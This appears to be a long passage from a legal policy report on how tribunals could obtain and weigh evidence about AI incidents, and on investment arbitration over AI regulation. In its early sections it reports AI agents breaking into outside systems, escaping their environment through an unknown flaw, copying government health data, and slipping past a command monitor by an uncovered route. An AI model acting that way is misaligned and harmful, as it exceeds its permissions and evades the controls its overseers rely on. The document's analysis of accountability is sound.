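The environment in which the system acted also changes after an incident. Victims fix the flaw, websites alter their pages, and other agents involved stop running. To work around this, Anthropic had another Claude model simulate the responses of outside systems, and accepted that these could not perfectly reproduce the original environment. Pustozerova and colleagues add that an incident may arise when several components interact, each of which works properly when an expert tests it alone.

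Investigators sometimes cannot rerun the model. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model responsible for most of it, and told the investigators that its own researchers could not use it either. That is a sensible way to contain a dangerous model, but the developer would need to keep the encrypted copy and the software that runs it so that an examiner in a later case could use them under supervision.

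### What repeated tests can prove

If a single rerun proves little, an examiner can run the system many times and measure how often the behaviour occurs. The numbers in the following example are invented. Suppose that an agent breaks into an outside system in one of every 1,000 runs. The chance that it does not do so in a given run is 0.999, and the chance that it never does so in *n* independent runs is 0.999 multiplied by itself *n* times. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one break-in, the examiner needs that figure to fall to 0.05 or less:

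0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2

The examiner therefore needs 2,995 runs. After 1,000 runs there would still be a 37% chance of having seen no break-in, so a developer who reran the agent 1,000 times without a problem would have shown very little. Yet if the company's agents completed a million runs a year, they would break into something about 1,000 times. Testing would also take a lot of agent time. Anthropic's incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours each, and at 10 hours a run the examiner would need almost 30,000 hours.

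Suppose next that the examiner tests a safeguard, such as a monitor that blocks suspicious commands. In 100,000 runs without it, the agent breaks in 400 times, or 0.4%. In another 100,000 runs with it, the agent breaks in 100 times, or 0.1%. The missing safeguard accounts for 300 of the 400 unsafeguarded break-ins:

(0.4 − 0.1) ÷ 0.4 = 75%

This assumes that the safeguard never causes additional break-ins. If it sometimes did, it would have prevented more than 75% of the break-ins that would have happened without it.

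The precision of the figure also depends on the number of runs. With 3,000 runs of each kind, the examiner would expect about 12 break-ins without the safeguard and three with it. The ratio would be the same, but with so few cases, the results would be compatible with a figure anywhere from about 11% to 93%. With 100,000 runs of each kind, the range narrows to about 69% to 80%.

Results can also depend on how the examiner sets up the test. Anthropic reran Mythos 5 with a reminder of which systems it was allowed to touch. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next step, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. Two honest experts could therefore test what sounds like the same safeguard and give a tribunal very different numbers.

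Even an accurate 75% would not prove that the missing safeguard caused a particular break-in, because it is an average for a group and does not identify which 300 cases the safeguard would have stopped. It also would not prove that this agent entered the victim's system, or that the agent behaved the same way outside the laboratory. If the logs showed that the agent had used a route the monitor did not cover, the monitor would have made no difference in that case, whatever the average.

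In a national court that asks only whether something is more likely than not, a 75% chance that the victim would have escaped harm without the AI system might be enough if there were no better evidence. An international court might want more, since the ICJ required a "sufficient degree of certainty" in the Srebrenica case. The figure would be more useful to a large group of victims. If 400 hospitals had suffered break-ins, a tribunal could estimate that about 300 would have escaped them without the AI system, and award a total sum without deciding which ones. The ICJ awarded Congo lump sums within the range the evidence supported, though it called this method exceptional.

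Australia could avoid most of this arithmetic over the Medicare breach, because the obvious safeguard, disconnecting the agent from the internet, would have kept it from reaching the portal. Isolation can fail, as it did when OpenAI's agents exploited an unknown flaw to escape their environment before the Hugging Face attack, but there is no sign that the Medicare agent had to break out of anything. To connect the breach to the American government, Australia would also have to show that a rule requiring isolation would have made OpenAI comply before June. It would help that OpenAI later isolated its research environments without any law requiring it.

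## Could a tribunal obtain that evidence from a company or a state?

Most of the evidence about the Medicare breach is on OpenAI's computers. When the company emailed Services Australia in September, it offered to brief the agency's security staff and provide "supporting evidence", according to Information Age. The offer was voluntary, and OpenAI would have chosen what to include.

A national court could have compelled disclosure. In November 2025, a judge hearing copyright suits by news publishers and authors in New York ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with users' identities removed. A company that defies such an order risks fines and may lose the case as a result. International tribunals have no officers to enforce their orders and usually cannot fine anyone for withholding a document. They rely instead on states' duty to cooperate and on adverse inference,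 a tribunal's conclusion that withheld evidence would have hurt the party that withheld it.

### Inference in place of direct proof

In October 1946 two British warships struck mines in the Corfu Channel, in Albanian waters. Britain had no access to Albania's records or coastguards, and nobody proved who had laid the mines. The International Court of Justice held in *The Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949) that a state in Britain's position should be allowed "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence", because Albania alone controlled the territory where the evidence was.

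The court then inferred that Albania had known about the mines. Albania had been watching the channel closely and had fired at passing ships. Naval experts appointed by the court estimated that laying the mines would have taken at least two hours, and the nearest mine was only 500 metres from the shore. The experts also sailed a blacked-out boat past a lookout post there on a moonless night, and observers on the shore clearly saw and heard it.

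The court accepted such inferences only if they left "no room for reasonable doubt", and it held that a state's control of its territory did not by itself prove that the state knew what happened there or shift the burden of proof. When the court asked Britain for the ships' orders, which might have shown whether they had been sent to spy on Albania's coastal defences, Britain pleaded naval secrecy and its witnesses refused to answer questions about the orders. The judges drew no adverse conclusion from this and relied on what the ships had done.

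*Corfu Channel* would help Australia less than it seems, because Albania's lookouts were watching the channel, whereas there is no sign that American officials were watching OpenAI's test runs. The reasoning would suit a case against a government that ran the agent itself or had inspectors inside the company.

### The WTO's duty to answer

WTO panels have clearer powers. Article 13 of the WTO's dispute rules gives a panel the right to seek information from "any individual or body", after informing the government concerned. Under the same rules, a member "should respond promptly and fully" to a panel's requests.

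Canada tested these powers in the late 1990s, when Brazil complained about Canadian subsidies for regional jets. Brazil suspected that the Export Development Corporation, a state lender, had financed a sale to the American airline group ASA on unusually generous terms. When the panel asked for the terms, Canada refused, arguing that Brazil had not yet made a convincing case and that the panel's procedures for protecting business secrets were inadequate. Canada had proposed those procedures itself, and the panel had made only one change to Canada's draft.

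In 1999 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that governments have a legal duty to answer a panel's requests for information, although the rule uses the word "should", because otherwise any government could stop a panel from finding the facts. It also ruled that a panel could ask for information before the complainant had proved anything, and could draw adverse inferences if a government refused. It stressed that such an inference is a reasonable conclusion from the facts, not a punishment.

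Brazil still lost the point. The panel had declined to infer that the financing was a subsidy, mainly because Brazil had not tried to show that the terms were better than the market offered. The Appellate Body said it "might well have concluded" otherwise, but found no legal error. Canada had broken its duty to answer but suffered no consequence in that case. Brazil began a second case, and in May 2001 it asked the new panel to demand the records of Canada's aircraft financing. Canada called the request premature. In 2002 the panel found that several of the financing deals were illegal export subsidies.

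An AI forum could avoid this problem with firmer rules. The WTO already has such rules for another type of subsidy case, in which a panel "should draw adverse inferences" from a party's failure to cooperate and may fill gaps with the best information available. Even then, a claimant would need some evidence of its own. For example, a hospital could use its server logs to show that an agent had entered its network. If the developer then refused to produce its monitoring records, a tribunal could infer that the monitoring had failed. Without the server logs, the tribunal would have little to connect the refusal to the hospital's loss.

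Adverse inference also works badly when the records no longer exist. A developer that has already deleted its logs under an ordinary retention policy has not refused a request, so a tribunal would need to order preservation early. In January 2020, before it had decided whether it could hear the case, the ICJ ordered Myanmar to preserve evidence related to alleged genocide against the Rohingya.

### When judges do not ask

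A power to request evidence is useful only if judges use it. Under Article 49 of its statute, the ICJ can call on either side to produce a document and must formally note any refusal. In Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia, the court declined to request what may have been the most important documents.

Serbia gave the UN's war crimes tribunal in The Hague the minutes of the Supreme Defence Council, a top decision-making body in Yugoslavia during the Bosnian war, for the trial of Slobodan Milošević, the former president. The tribunal agreed to keep parts of them secret for reasons of national security. A Serbian official said that a major concern was the effect the records might have on the genocide case, according to the Institute for War & Peace Reporting's *Could Key Records Have Altered ICJ Ruling?* (2007). After the tribunal agreed, a member of Serbia's legal team told lawyers that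 "we could not believe our luck", according to memoria.cat's *Srebrenica, la vergonya d'Europa*.

The minutes mattered because Bosnia had to show that Serbia controlled the Bosnian Serb forces. A former Yugoslav president had testified that in 1993 the council formalised its support for Bosnian Serb officers. Bosnia asked the ICJ to order Serbia to produce unedited copies of the minutes. According to Bosnia's representative, Sakib Softić, the court replied that it already had enough evidence. It then ruled in 2007 that the evidence did not prove Serbian control.

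The court's vice-president, Awn Shawkat Al-Khasawneh, dissented, arguing that the documents would probably have helped clarify the central questions. He thought the court should have demanded the unedited records and, if Serbia refused, allowed Bosnia to rely more freely on inference, as in *Corfu Channel*. The Institute for Research of Genocide Canada's *Canadian Parliament Adopts Srebrenica Genocide Resolution* reproduces a summary of his dissent.

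No one can know whether the full minutes would have changed the result. The judges in Milošević's trial had seen them and found enough evidence for the genocide charges to continue, but the ICJ required a higher standard of proof. Still, the court could have asked for the documents with little effort. A ruling that a claimant has failed to prove something is hard to defend when the judges have chosen not to request the best evidence of it. An AI forum should have to request evidence that a claimant has identified as important, or explain why not.

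### The European court's duty to cooperate

The European Court of Human Rights treats a state's refusal to provide evidence as a separate violation of the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 38 obliges states to provide "all necessary facilities" for the court's investigations, and the court's rules allow it to draw inferences when a state withholds evidence.

In *Janowiec* (2013), relatives of Polish prisoners whom the Soviet secret police had murdered in 1940 complained about Russia's investigation of the killings. Russia had classified its decision to close the investigation as top secret and refused to give the court a copy. The court held that it had no power to judge the investigation, because the main events came long before Russia joined the convention. But it found that Russia had breached Article 38 by withholding the decision, and noted that Russia could have removed sensitive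 passages or provided a summary.

*Al Nashiri v. Poland* (2014) shows that a court can establish facts from other sources when a state withholds evidence. Abd al-Rahim al-Nashiri, a Saudi detainee at Guantánamo Bay, said that the CIA had held and tortured him at a secret prison in Poland. The Polish government withheld documents from its criminal investigation, saying that the court could not guarantee their secrecy. The judges relied instead on flight records, declassified American documents and the testimony of investigators, some of it heard in private. They found that the prison had existed and that Poland had known what the CIA was doing there. In 2023 the court adopted a special procedure for highly sensitive documents, which should make it harder for states to withhold evidence on secrecy grounds.

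These flight records came from outside the Polish government. An AI case may have fewer independent sources, because an agent's reasoning, instructions and test history are usually stored only on the developer's systems.

### Evidence in a company's hands

In all these cases, the respondent state itself withheld the evidence. But a tribunal judging the United States over the Medicare breach would find that OpenAI had the logs and the American government did not. An inference against the government would be fair only if it could have obtained the records and did not try. In *Corfu Channel*, the ICJ said that a state may have to explain, up to a point, how it has used its means of inquiry, but it did not require states to seize private companies' files.

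An arbitral tribunal can seek evidence directly from a company that is a party to the case. Each side usually asks the other for specific documents, and the tribunal decides any disputes. Many tribunals follow the International Bar Association's rules on evidence, last revised in 2020. The party requesting evidence has to identify a document or a narrow category of documents, and explain why they are relevant to the case and material to its outcome. The other side can object on grounds such as legal privilege, commercial confidentiality or political sensitivity. If a party withholds a document without a good explanation, the tribunal may infer that the document would harm that party's case.

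This procedure is much closer to what an AI claimant needs, but the narrow requests could be a problem because someone outside the company may not know that a particular monitoring log or message board exists. An AI forum could require developers to produce the basic records of an incident at the start, before anyone asks for them.

Arbitrators cannot order someone who is not a party to the case to produce evidence, so they may need help from national courts. A US statute, Section 1782, lets federal judges order people and companies in their districts to provide evidence for "a foreign or international tribunal". In 2022 the US Supreme Court held that this phrase covers only bodies with governmental authority, which excluded private commercial arbitration and the investment panel in the case before it. In 2024 a federal appeals court in New York held that the phrase did not cover an ICSID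 tribunal either.

An AI forum with official authority from its member states would have a better chance of qualifying. If it qualified, a claimant could ask a judge in San Francisco to order OpenAI to produce its records, even if the company had never accepted the forum's jurisdiction. Foreign courts already qualify, so Services Australia could make the same request for a lawsuit in Australia. The judge could reject a request that was too broad and would have to respect legal privileges.

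A treaty could also require governments to obtain evidence from their own companies. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime already requires its members to have powers to preserve computer data quickly and order companies to produce it, including at another member's request. Those powers are for criminal investigations. Extending them to an AI forum would be a modest legal change, but the governments of the countries where the main AI developers are based would have to agree.

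### Protecting trade secrets

Developers have good reasons to resist disclosure. A rival could learn from their training methods, an attacker could exploit security details, and anyone who stole a model's parameters could run it without its safeguards. Logs may also contain customers' private data.

WTO panels have long handled secrets of this kind by limiting who can see business confidential information and how they may use it. In the dispute over subsidies to Airbus, approved people read the most sensitive material in secure rooms, on computers without a network connection. The public ruling in the WTO's *Measures Affecting Trade in Large Civil Aircraft* (2018) has the confidential passages blacked out.

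Another method is to show the secrets only to a neutral expert. The International Bar Association's rules let a tribunal appoint an expert to review a disputed document and report on whether an objection to its disclosure is justified, without the tribunal or the other side seeing it. WTO panels can also consult a group of experts, who may receive confidential information that the parties cannot see. Whoever supplied the information must then provide a non-confidential summary. Investment arbitrators have also appointed their own experts, including in a dispute over oil pollution in Ecuador.

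Some AI evaluators already work under similar restrictions. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

The examiner can also go to the developer. In 2024, lawyers for authors suing OpenAI in California agreed to inspect its training data at the company's San Francisco office, on a secured computer with no internet connection. In the New York case, however, the publishers' lawyers had spent more than 150 hours searching training data on machines that OpenAI provided when the company's engineers erased some of their results. The lawyers did not allege that the erasure was deliberate, and OpenAI blamed a settings change that the lawyers had requested. A tribunal's experts should keep records of their work on equipment that the developer does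 not control.

Closed review is unfair to the side that cannot see the evidence. If a neutral expert reports that a developer's monitor was working, the claimant needs a way to challenge that conclusion. One compromise is to let each side name a few lawyers and technical advisers who can read the logs under a strict duty of secrecy, and to publish a summary. The model's parameters should stay on the developer's premises, where an expert could run agreed tests. Most claims depend mainly on logs and safety reports, so keeping the parameters there would rarely prevent a fair hearing.

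### Source code clauses in trade agreements

A respondent might also argue that a trade agreement protects its software from inspection. Many recent agreements stop governments from demanding source code in return for access to their markets. Software companies wanted these clauses partly because they feared governments would pass their code to local competitors.

| Agreement | What it prohibits | Main exceptions |
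|---|---|---|
| CPTPP, a Pacific trade pact that includes Australia, Japan and the United Kingdom (in force since 2018) | Requiring access to source code as a condition of import, distribution, sale or use | Critical infrastructure and anything other than mass-market software; commercial contracts; patent disputes; changes to code that the law requires |
| USMCA, between the United States, Mexico and Canada (2020) | The same, and also requiring access to algorithms expressed in the code | A regulator or judicial authority of a member country can demand code for a specific investigation or proceeding, with safeguards against leaks |
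| EU–New Zealand agreement (2024) | Requiring access to source code as a condition of import, export, distribution, sale or use | Regulators, police, courts and bodies that certify products can examine code to check compliance with the law, including rules against bias |

In October 2023 the United States withdrew its support for such a clause in the WTO's talks on electronic commerce, saying that governments needed room to regulate technology companies. The text that negotiators published in 2024 does not include one.

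None of these agreements mentions an international AI tribunal. The USMCA exception covers a regulatory body or judicial authority "of a Party", which most naturally means a national one. But a tribunal may not need the exception, because the prohibition applies to governments that make access to code a condition of doing business, and a tribunal would be asking for evidence in a particular dispute.

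The risk is greater if a government requires every AI company that sells in its market to give the tribunal access to its source code. That would look like a condition of sale, and the government would have to argue that an international tribunal counts as one of its own judicial authorities. It could instead have a national court order the disclosure and pass the material on, though a respondent might object to the transfer. States that create an AI forum should say explicitly that source code clauses between them do not apply to the forum's requests.

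These clauses would not protect much of the most useful evidence, such as an agent's activity log or an email about its safeguards, because it is not source code. It is less clear whether a model's parameters count as source code, because they are numbers that training produces rather than instructions that a programmer writes. Australia would not face this issue with the United States, because their 2005 free trade agreement has no source code clause.

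### Europe's rule for defective products

The EU has a stronger remedy for companies that withhold evidence. Its new product liability directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. EU countries must apply it to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A person who claims that a product injured them must first present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The court can then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate, while protecting trade secrets.

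If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective, though the manufacturer can try to prove otherwise. The claimant normally also has to prove damage and a causal link. But if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect, a causal link or both, as long as the claimant shows that they are likely.

The EU's presumption differs from the WTO's approach mainly because it is compulsory. In the aircraft case, the panel could decide how much weight to give Canada's silence, and gave it almost none. Under a rule like the EU's, Brazil would have needed only a plausible claim, and Canada would then have had to produce the financing terms or prove that they were not a subsidy.

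The directive would not have helped with the Medicare breach. It entitles individuals to compensation for death, injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data they do not use for professional purposes. Services Australia is not an individual, and the agent copied data without destroying any. The EU also relies on national courts that already have power over companies in their markets. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability, which would have added disclosure rules for negligence claims over high-risk systems.

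An AI forum could still adopt the same sequence of a plausible claim, an order to disclose and a presumption that the respondent can rebut. It would need to apply this sequence only to respondents that have the evidence or can get it. Otherwise, a government could lose because a company had refused to cooperate with it.

### What outsiders get today

Without a tribunal, outsiders see what AI companies agree to show them. One of the closest recent inspections was METR's study of whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test results, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic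 gave it free use of its models for the work.

Anthropic could decline individual requests for information. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither asked to test the unreleased models nor received access to them. But the access it did receive exceeded its expectations, and it kept control of its methods and conclusions.

The public saw far less. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to say that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could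 and could not discuss. Some redactions were difficult to describe without revealing the confidential information.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check but defended them as commercially necessary. They may have been, but the private evidence differed noticeably from the public account. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. According to Brinsa, the private version of the same report put the central estimate of the speedup just below two and called it "plausible" that the true figure was higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its own early warning threshold.

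AI companies can be less secretive than this. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside their own companies. METR stated that, except where the report said otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

METR was studying the pace of research, which is more commercially sensitive than most records of a single accident, and it had Anthropic's cooperation. A company facing a large damages claim would have more reason to withhold evidence, and a tribunal could not ask the losing side to accept a ruling based mainly on evidence that side had never seen. The judges would need access that does not depend on the company's consent, and the right to decide which redactions are justified.

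## Could AI companies use investment arbitration against states that regulate them?

Some AI companies can already take a government to an international tribunal. In investor-state arbitration the company is normally the claimant, so a developer whose system did harm abroad could sue the government that tried to restrain it. Reza Eftekhar, a legal adviser at the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal, thinks treaty claims over AI are very likely and may already exist (*Artificial Intelligence Disputes in Investment Treaty Arbitrations*, 2026). Lightfoot, Nascimbene and Kryvoi describe arbitration over technology as a new but growing field (*Technology-Based Disputes and Investment Treaty Arbitration*, 2026).

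In an early example, investors in the American parent of the South Korean online retailer Coupang filed notices of dispute under the US-South Korea trade agreement after a data breach at the retailer. They complained that the Korean government had treated Coupang's Korean subsidiary more harshly than comparable Korean and Chinese companies, according to the law firm White & Case's survey of recent cases, *National security implications in ISDS vis-à-vis AI regulation*. If Australia's planned AI regulator punished a foreign developer after a breach like the one at Medicare, the developer might make the same complaint.

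### Fair treatment and indirect expropriation

Most investment treaties promise foreign investors "fair and equitable treatment", a phrase that few older treaties define. Tribunals have interpreted it to forbid arbitrary or discriminatory conduct, and many also use it to protect an investor's legitimate expectations, especially where the state made specific promises.

Treaties also require compensation for expropriation. A state expropriates directly when it seizes a factory. It does so indirectly when it leaves the investor as the legal owner but destroys substantially all of the investment's value, such as by cancelling the only permit that lets the factory operate. In the CMS case, the tribunal rejected the expropriation claim because CMS still owned its shares in the pipeline operator, which was still running its business. But it held that Argentina had treated CMS unfairly by abandoning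 the tariff rules it had used to attract investors.

Eftekhar describes how new AI rules could lead to a claim for unfair treatment. A company might invest in a country that has no AI law, and the government might later classify its product as high-risk and impose expensive obligations. The company could then argue that the change frustrated the expectations behind its investment. An order to replace a data centre's equipment with greener machines could lead to a similar claim.

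A developer's argument that new regulation defeated its expectations is weak if the government promised nothing, since the absence of an AI law is not a commitment never to pass one. Developers would also struggle to say that regulation surprised them after their own leaders had warned the public about AI.

An order to reveal source code could support an expropriation claim. Eftekhar reasons that disclosure might pass a company's intellectual property to others, and the investment might then lose most of its value. That could happen if the government published the code or gave it to a local rival. It is much less likely if a few inspectors read the code in confidence, because the company could keep selling its product.

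Withdrawing a licence is riskier for a state, because it can end a business overnight and usually targets one company. *AI Data Center Buildout* (2026), a guide for investors by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, notes that claimants treat the arbitrary loss of a permit as indirect expropriation. A regulator that gave reasons, heard the company's side and applied the same rules to local firms would have a good defence. If the state lost anyway, the tribunal would normally order it to pay compensation rather than restore the licence.

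### When does a subscription count as an investment?

A company can use these protections only if it has made an investment in the host state. The ICSID Convention does not define "investment". Many tribunals follow *Salini v. Morocco* (2001), where the tribunal looked for a contribution of money or other assets, a certain duration, some risk and a contribution to the host state's development. Tribunals disagree about whether the contribution to development is necessary. Most treaties also require the investment to be in the host state's territory.

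An American company that sells chatbot subscriptions to Australians from servers in Oregon, and has no office, staff or equipment in Australia, looks like an exporter rather than an investor there. In 2013 a tribunal rejected a claim by Apotex, a Canadian drug maker that sold medicines in the United States through other firms and had spent heavily on applications for American approval. The tribunal held that neither the sales nor the applications were an investment in the United States.

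A local office can help a foreign company qualify as an investor, even if the company does most of its work elsewhere. SGS, a Swiss company, inspected goods bound for the Philippines, mostly in the exporting countries. In 2004 a tribunal accepted that SGS had invested in the Philippines, partly because its substantial Manila office organised the service.

Eftekhar considers it arguable that an AI subscription business is an investment if the country requires a licence or local servers. Local servers are the stronger basis, because after *Apotex* a company that had only a licence might well lose. A data centre would almost certainly qualify, and Quinn Emanuel adds that loans, land leases and grid connections may too, depending on the treaty. Data centres made up more than a fifth of the world's investment in new foreign projects in 2025, according to a UN report that Eftekhar cites, so many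 more companies will soon have assets to protect.

The Australian review advises bringing AI companies into the country for leverage, but offices and computers there would also help a company qualify as a protected investor.

OpenAI could not sue Australia under the country's trade agreement with the United States, so it would have to claim through a subsidiary in a country whose treaty with Australia allows arbitration, as Philip Morris tried to do.

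### The tobacco cases

In April 2010 the Australian government announced that cigarettes would have to be sold in plain packs without logos. In February 2011 Philip Morris Asia, a Hong Kong company, bought the Philip Morris group's Australian business, and then brought a claim under a 1993 treaty between Australia and Hong Kong. In December 2015 the tribunal dismissed the case as an abuse of rights, because the dispute was foreseeable when the company bought the business and it had done so mainly to gain access to the treaty.

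The tribunal therefore never decided whether plain packaging was fair or an expropriation. Australia spent about A$24 million on the case and recovered roughly half.

An AI company would face the same objection if it moved its Australian assets to, say, Singapore after ministers had promised new penalties, but not if it had set up there earlier for ordinary business reasons. Quinn Emanuel advises investors to arrange treaty protection before any dispute is foreseeable. Some newer agreements make this harder. HFW's *Asia’s Investment Treaty Landscape* describes a clause in the agreement between Australia, New Zealand and the South-East Asian states that can deny protection to companies with no substantial business where they are incorporated.

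Philip Morris claimed about $22 million from Uruguay under its treaty with Switzerland, and Uruguay had to defend its tobacco rules on the merits. The rules required health warnings to cover 80% of each cigarette packet. They also allowed only one variety of each brand, so that smokers would not think the "light" or "blue" version was safer.

In 2016 the tribunal rejected every claim. It found no expropriation, because the business had kept most of its value and the rules were a legitimate use of the state's power to protect public health. On fair treatment, it held that governments deserve deference on health policy and that investors cannot expect general laws to stay the same without a specific commitment. Gary Born, one of the three arbitrators, dissented over the single-variety rule, which he considered arbitrary. The tribunal ordered Philip Morris to pay $7 million towards Uruguay's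 costs.

The Uruguay award is the best precedent for a government that regulates AI in good faith. But Uruguay could rely on decades of research on smoking, and the World Health Organization supported its position in the case. A government that restricted an AI model because of harm it might cause would have less evidence, so it should keep a careful record of its reasons.

### Huawei's claim against Sweden

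Governments often restrict technology for security reasons, and Huawei's claim against Sweden may show how tribunals will treat such measures. In 2020 the Swedish telecoms regulator barred the Chinese company's equipment from 5G networks. A Swedish appeals court upheld the ban in June 2022 (Mukherjee, 2022, *Swedish court upholds ban on Huawei sale of 5G gear*). By then Huawei had filed a claim at ICSID alleging discrimination, unfair treatment and indirect expropriation. UNCTAD lists the amount claimed as 5.2 billion kronor, about $569 million.

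Sweden argues that Huawei has no protected investment because it holds its Swedish shares through a Dutch company, according to ICSID's *Procedural Order No. 3* (2023). Sweden asked the tribunal to rule on its objections first, but the tribunal refused because they were intertwined with the merits, as Law360's *ICSID Denies Sweden's Request To Bifurcate Huawei's 5G Ban Claim* (2023) reported. The hearing took place in London in late 2024, and ICSID's *Procedural Order No. 8* (2024) set a May 2025 deadline for the final written arguments. White & Case described the case as still under way in 2026, and no award is publicly known almost five years after Huawei filed its claim.

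Earlier rulings on security give little guidance. India cancelled a satellite contract with the company Devas, and two groups of investors brought separate claims. One tribunal rejected India's security defence, while the other concluded that security concerns explained 60% of the cancellation and reduced the damages accordingly. In a third case, over a telecoms company in Canada, the tribunal largely deferred to the government. A state that banned a Chinese AI model could not be confident which approach the arbitrators would take.

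A state's exposure would also depend on the age of its treaty. Gáspár-Szilágyi, in *When the Dragon comes Home to Roost*, finds that China's older treaties with EU countries allow no investor arbitration, or allow it only over the amount of compensation for an expropriation. Sweden's treaty with China dates from 1982, but the two countries amended it to let investors sue.

National courts can also order states to compensate companies for security measures, even without an investment treaty. In June 2026 a Copenhagen court ordered the Danish state to pay the telecoms firm TDC NET $12 million because an order to remove Huawei equipment had gone further than the rules allowed (Xu, 2026, *Danish court orders state to pay telecoms firm US$12m for Huawei gear*).

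### Do claims deter regulation?

Critics fear that governments will drop or delay good rules to avoid being sued, an effect they call regulatory chill. The best-known example is New Zealand, whose government said in 2013 that it would hold back its plain packaging law for tobacco until the challenges to Australia's were settled. The law took effect only in 2018. Australia was also facing complaints at the WTO, so investment arbitration was not the only cause of the delay.

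The Swedish energy company Vattenfall has taken Germany to investment arbitration twice, with different effects. In 2009 it claimed $1.4 billion over the permits for a coal-fired power station in Hamburg. The parties settled in 2011, and the city relaxed its conditions on the use of river water. In 2012 Vattenfall claimed €4.7 billion over Germany's decision to abandon nuclear power. UNCTAD records a settlement of €1.425 billion, though Germany's constitutional court had already ruled that the utilities were entitled to some compensation. Germany still closed its reactors.

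Research on regulatory chill, in which governments hold back from regulating for fear of legal claims, has produced mixed results, partly because rules that officials never propose are hard to detect. Christine Côté's 2014 doctoral thesis found no evidence of it in Canadian health, safety and environmental regulation. Gus Van Harten and Dayna Scott interviewed officials, mostly in Ontario, for a 2016 study and found that ministries had changed how they vetted proposals to account for the risk of trade and investment claims. Carolina Moehlecke's 2020 study of tobacco policy suggests that governments held back from adopting a measure while another country was defending it against a legal challenge.

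The evidence better supports the fear that arbitration will delay regulation than the fear that it will make governments abandon it. Delay would still be serious for AI, because if a government waits five years for a tribunal's decision, its rule may cover models that nobody uses any more. Poorer countries have more reason to wait because they are less able to pay legal costs. Uruguay accepted help with its costs from Michael Bloomberg's charity, but a small state facing one of the world's richest companies might not find such a donor.

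States can lose even when they invoke the public interest. Tanzania cancelled a Swedish company's sugar project, citing harm to wildlife, and in 2022 a tribunal ordered Tanzania to pay $165 million. When Peru revoked the legal basis for a silver mine after local protests, the tribunal in *Bear Creek v. Peru* (2017) found an indirect expropriation. It awarded $18 million, a small part of the company's claim, because the project was too speculative to value on its expected profits. Opposition to data centres could lead to similar disputes, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel has drawn the comparison with mining.

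### Treaties that leave room for regulation

Newer treaties give states more protection. The 2016 agreement between the EU and Canada replaces the vague promise of fair treatment with a list of breaches, such as manifest arbitrariness and denial of justice. Under the same agreement, non-discriminatory measures to protect health, safety or the environment are not indirect expropriation unless they are manifestly excessive. Under the CPTPP, a Pacific trade pact, disappointing an investor's expectations is not enough on its own to breach the treaty. The pact also lets members exclude tobacco controls from investor arbitration, and they could agree to do the same for AI safety rules.

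How far a treaty exception protects a state depends on its wording. In 2021 a tribunal ruled on Colombia's restrictions on gold mining in a high-altitude wetland. Colombia's treaty with Canada had an exception for environmental measures, but the majority held that it did not remove the duty to compensate the mining company, Eco Oro. The tribunal awarded nothing in 2024 because Eco Oro had not proved its loss, but an exception for AI regulation should still state that a government acting within it owes no compensation.

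*Regulating Artificial Intelligence in International Investment Law* (2023) concludes that existing exceptions are too narrow for the concerns AI raises. Most treaties are also old. Quinn Emanuel, using UNCTAD's database, counts at least 2,608 investment agreements in force. States would have to renegotiate them one by one or leave them, as some have done.

### How Ecuador won damages from oil companies

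When a company sues a state, the state can sometimes bring a counterclaim in the same case. Ecuador did this successfully against two oil companies, the American firm Burlington Resources and the French firm Perenco. They were partners in two oil fields in the Amazon, which Perenco operated. When oil prices rose, Ecuador took up to 99% of the extra revenue. The companies withheld payment, Ecuador seized their oil, and they stopped work in 2009. Ecuador then took over the fields, and both companies claimed compensation at ICSID.

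Ecuador counterclaimed that Burlington and Perenco had polluted the soil and groundwater, and asked for more than $2 billion in each case. Under Article 46 of the ICSID Convention, a tribunal must decide counterclaims "arising directly out of the subject-matter of the dispute" if a party requests it and the parties' consent covers them. Consent was not a problem in these cases, because Burlington agreed in 2011 that the tribunal could settle the matter for good, which protected it from a second lawsuit elsewhere, and Perenco did not object to the tribunal's jurisdiction.

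The companies had broken a duty under Ecuador's own law, so Ecuador did not have to show that a private company owed it a duty under international law.

| | Burlington | Perenco |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation for the company | $380 million (2017) | $449 million (2019), later cut to about $412 million |
| Damages for Ecuador | $41.8 million, including $2.6 million for neglected roads and equipment | $54.4 million |
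| Basis of liability for pollution | Liability without fault | Fault until Ecuador's new constitution of October 2008, liability without fault afterwards |
| How the tribunal established the damage | Experts from both sides and a visit to the oil fields | An independent expert whom the tribunal appointed |

In both cases the company largely had to show that someone else was responsible for pollution at its sites. The awards were far smaller than the claims, mainly because Ecuador wanted the land restored to its natural state, while the tribunals required a clean-up only where pollution exceeded legal limits. In the Perenco case the tribunal also deducted what Burlington had already been ordered to pay, so that Ecuador would not be compensated twice for the same damage.

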